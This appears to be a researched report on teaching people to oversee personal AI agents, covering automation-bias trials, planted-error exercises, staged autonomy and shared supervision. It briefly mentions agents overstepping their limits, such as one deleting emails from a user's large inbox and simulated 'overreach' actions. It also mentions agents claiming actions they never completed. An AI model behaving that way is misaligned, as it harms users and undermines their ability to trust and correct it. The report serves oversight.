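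Private users have expertise in their own affairs, which helps them resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to rate a mammogram correctly but still erred more than half the time.

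Private users should start with tasks they know well. Someone who has booked their own travel for years will supervise an agent better when it books their trips than when it prepares their first tax return.

### Training methods and their evidence

No controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taught private users to supervise a personal agent and then measured whether they got better at it. Trials in neighbouring fields suggest that general lessons are not enough.

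*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average.

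The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. But the trial shows that people can accept some of AI's mistakes even after spending 20 hours learning about them.

**Practice with planted errors** targets the skill more directly. The simulated day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* would make a good exercise, since seven of its 18 everyday actions are overreach. Yan built it to compare permission systems, and nobody has tested it as training. A teacher could turn it into a course by showing learners which overreach they approved and what should have alerted them, then giving them a new day with different errors. Later days should contain one bad action or none, because learners who expect seven will be more suspicious than real use warrants.

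Training people to spot fakes can have lasting effects. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), people trained to recognise AI-generated faces took another test five months later. Among the 342 who returned, average accuracy changed by between −7.3% and +6.4%, depending on the type of image and training, and even the largest changes were not statistically significant. However, the participants knew to look for fakes, and the user of an agent usually doesn't.

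An exercise should also make learners act on what they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of instances where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. A learner who thinks a payment looks odd but approves it anyway hasn't learned to supervise, so the exercise should count refusals and corrections. It should also count false alarms against learners, so that they can't get full marks by refusing everything.

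**Feedback on missed errors** has some direct support, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed more hidden defects after seeing their first results. Every participant got the feedback, so part of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked, compared with their usual standard, were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. It may therefore be more useful for users to ask whether they checked as carefully as usual than whether they are sure.

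How long the benefit lasts probably depends on what people have learned. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people about AI by letting them run into its failures, but supports the method only with informal classroom observation. It also notes that similar protection against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a reminder, which seems to conflict with the five-month result for fake faces. One explanation is that people remember for months what an error looks like but stop looking for errors within days, or even after one successful task. If so, users need only occasional lessons but a regular time to check the agent's work.

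**Explanations at the moment of granting access** would tell users what a permission covers. The closest evidence is about persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. A brief warning that chatbots can be told to persuade, and may present facts selectively, reduced the change in beliefs by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

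Case-by-case warnings may also help doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors received diagnostic suggestions, half of them wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, but because they saw both cues, it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light also did some of the checking for them, so their own checking skills may not have improved.

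For permissions, the method is still only a proposal. A sentence such as "The agent will share your pickup address with buyers without asking you" might well have stopped Matt Robb from choosing "always allow". But users see permission screens often, usually while trying to do something else, so the warning might lose its effect much faster than it would in a single experiment.

Two papers describe trials that could settle some of this, but neither reports results. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests giving a checking tool to teams in random order, then testing whether people can still find errors without it. A separately randomized training programme would show whether deliberate practice makes up for the skill people lose by using the tool. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes testing people without AI help, for example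 7 to 14 days after they have practised with it.

### Widening autonomy one skill at a time

Staged autonomy means giving an agent more freedom at one kind of task once it has done that task well. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a detailed version for professionals. For each skill, the agent first observes. It then produces practice drafts, and a person reviews every one. Next it produces real drafts, which take effect only after approval. Finally, it works alone under monitoring.

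Promoting an agent to more freedom depends mainly on its correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. The rate must be lower than it was three batches earlier and below a fixed ceiling, and the person must explicitly agree. For example, if an agent writes replies in batches of 20 and needs 6, 4, 3 and then 1 correction, its rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, so with a ceiling of 10% the user may promote it. If quality drops, the software automatically takes the added freedom away. Applied strictly, the rule would block an agent that had needed no corrections from the start, because its rate couldn't fall. A private user can ignore the requirement that the rate fall.

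Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that the correction rate also falls when the reviewer stops paying attention. Even with a perfect reviewer, 20 clean drafts are only modest evidence that an agent is reliable, since an agent that gets 14% of drafts wrong has about a 5% chance of producing 20 good ones in a row. If the reviewer notices only 40% of errors, an agent that gets 35% of drafts wrong has the same chance of getting 20 in a row past the reviewer without a correction. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to check that the reviewer is still reading.

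They tested parts of their software on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with another model as judge. These tests didn't measure whether staged autonomy makes people better supervisors, so for now the case for the method rests on reasoning. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that trust in automation can collapse after an unexpected error. Having separate stages for each skill can limit that loss of trust. After a bad hotel booking, the user can take away the agent's freedom to book hotels and still let it sort receipts.

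The user has to define each skill narrowly. Summer Yue's agent sorted a small inbox well for weeks before it began deleting emails from her large one. A much bigger inbox, a new account or a new group of recipients should count as a new skill and start at an earlier stage.

### What one current course covers

PIAIC's *AI Fluency* is a free online crash course from a Pakistani education programme. Reading it takes about 30 minutes, and the practice takes another 15 to 20. It teaches a framework of delegation, description, discernment and diligence, which Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed in courses with Anthropic. The course covers agents as well as chatbots, and points out that an agent set up on Monday may be working on Thursday while the user is asleep.

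| Supervision skill | What the course teaches |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to delegate | Split each job between person and AI, with a reason for each part |
| Setting limits | Decide what the agent may read, above what amount a person must approve, and whether it may send or only draft |
| Granting permissions | Mostly left to a later course on prompting |
| Answering approval requests | Keep high-impact decisions for a person, with little on how to judge a request |
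| Checking the work | Don't believe "I have sent the email" until the tool shows the sent message |
| Noticing drift | Watch for mistakes that return after correction |
| Stopping and repairing | Take a task back when the work isn't paying off, and check irreversible steps before they happen |

The course is good on delegation and checking. It advises treating an agent's claim to have acted as "a sentence, not an event". Its emphasis on complete instructions over clever wording has some support. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* cites a study of beginners' failed programming prompts in which adding the correct technical terms hardly helped, but the amount of information in the prompt predicted success.

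The course is weakest on what to do when an agent goes wrong. None of its eight main ideas covers revoking access, stopping a running agent or recognising prompt injection. Learners do the exercises in a chat window, where they can practise describing and evaluating work but not controlling an account.

PIAIC's *Meet Your Personal AI Employee* favours teaching the most useful 80% and letting users learn the rest through real use. This is sensible for drafting, which people do every day, but poorly suited to emergencies, because a user may go a year without needing to stop an agent and then have 30 seconds to do it.

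### People who need help supervising

The people in these trials were mostly doctors, programmers and online volunteers. There is hardly any evidence about people with little time, low digital skill or a cognitive impairment, although some of them could benefit most from an agent that pays bills and keeps track of appointments.

The time a busy person has for checking should determine how much the agent does. Someone who has 20 minutes a week and needs two minutes to check each message or payment can check ten. If the agent sends or pays 30 times a week, 20 of those actions go unchecked. The user can limit the agent to ten such actions a week or have it only prepare drafts for the other 20. If the user kept all 30 and read faster, they would become inattentive again, which would make the checks useless.

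Someone with low digital skill may know what they want the agent to do and still not understand a permission screen. A relative or a library volunteer could set up the enforced limits, such as a card with a low spending cap and a separate email address, while the user decides what the agent is for. The helper needs to come back because permissions and products change.

Supervising an agent is especially hard for users with a cognitive impairment. They may forget having granted a permission or approve a request because it looks official, and their ability may also vary from day to day. There is a good case for sharing supervision with a second person, who takes on specific decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends a similar arrangement for organisations, with a second reviewer for consequential actions and reviewers who don't benefit from approving them.

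At home, the user might approve everyday actions while the user's daughter approves payments over $50 and any payment to a new recipient. The daughter would see amounts and recipients but not private messages. The user could still stop the agent at any time. If the daughter also borrows money from the user, someone else should approve payments to her or review the monthly statement.

Shared supervision can expose the user's private life or give a controlling relative more power. The helper may know too little about a request to judge it, and may become as complacent as anyone else. Each person may assume the other has checked, so it is best to write down who checks what. The product also needs to give the helper a separate login with limited access. If the two share a password, the log can't show who approved a payment, and the helper can read everything. Sharing a login also doesn't by itself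 give the helper legal authority over the user's money.

Delegating all supervision decisions to someone else makes sense only when the user can't make them even with help. If nobody trustworthy is available, an agent with read-only access can still remind the user of appointments and unpaid bills without acting on them.

### A plan for the first month

The plan below is for someone who wants an agent's help with email and appointments and already has backups and a way to stop the agent. It combines giving the agent autonomy in stages, planting errors, and doing some of the work by hand. No trial has tested this combination, and the thresholds are judgment calls.

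| Week | What the agent may do | What the user practises | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read one folder or a separate email address, and make suggestions | Do the same task by hand first, then compare | The user can explain each difference |
| 2 | Draft replies and calendar entries | Check every draft, then look for errors that a friend has planted in saved copies | The last 20 drafts needed no more than one correction, and the user found the planted errors |
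| 3 | Edit the calendar alone, without inviting anyone | Read the log every evening, and stop the agent once in the middle of a harmless job | No serious errors, and the stop worked |
| 4 | Send replies to known contacts after approval | Refuse one request and see what the agent does next, then review all permissions | Keep approval on for at least another month |

Doing a task by hand in the first week gives the user something to compare the agent's work with and shows what the agent would have to know. Someone who sorts their own messages for a few days may realise that they always answer their sister first, a rule they would not otherwise have thought to write down.

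For the test in the second week, a friend takes copies of ten drafts and alters three, changing a date, an amount or a recipient. If no friend is available, a separate chatbot can plant the errors. The user knows there may be errors but not how many. Someone who notices 40% of errors has about a 6% chance of finding all three, while someone who notices 90% has a 73% chance, so the test separates careful readers from careless ones fairly well. More than one false alarm should count as a fail. The copies must stay out of the agent's reach, in case it sends one.

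The plan leaves out payments because most people make too few in a month to learn much about how the agent handles them, and one mistake could cost more than the agent saves.

The plan takes nearly seven hours, at ten minutes a day and half an hour each weekend. An agent that saves half an hour a week would take about 13 weeks to save that much time. Someone who expects to save less might do better to stay at the drafting stage, which needs less preparation because nothing goes out unless the user sends it.

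After the first month, the user can promote one skill at a time to the next stage. If the agent makes a serious error, the user moves that skill back a stage the same day. A major model update is a reason to repeat the ten-draft test. Because alertness fades quickly, checking at a fixed time each week works better than checking whenever something feels wrong. Once a month, the user should also do one of the agent's jobs by hand, such as answering a full day's email, to keep track of who writes to them and what those people expect.
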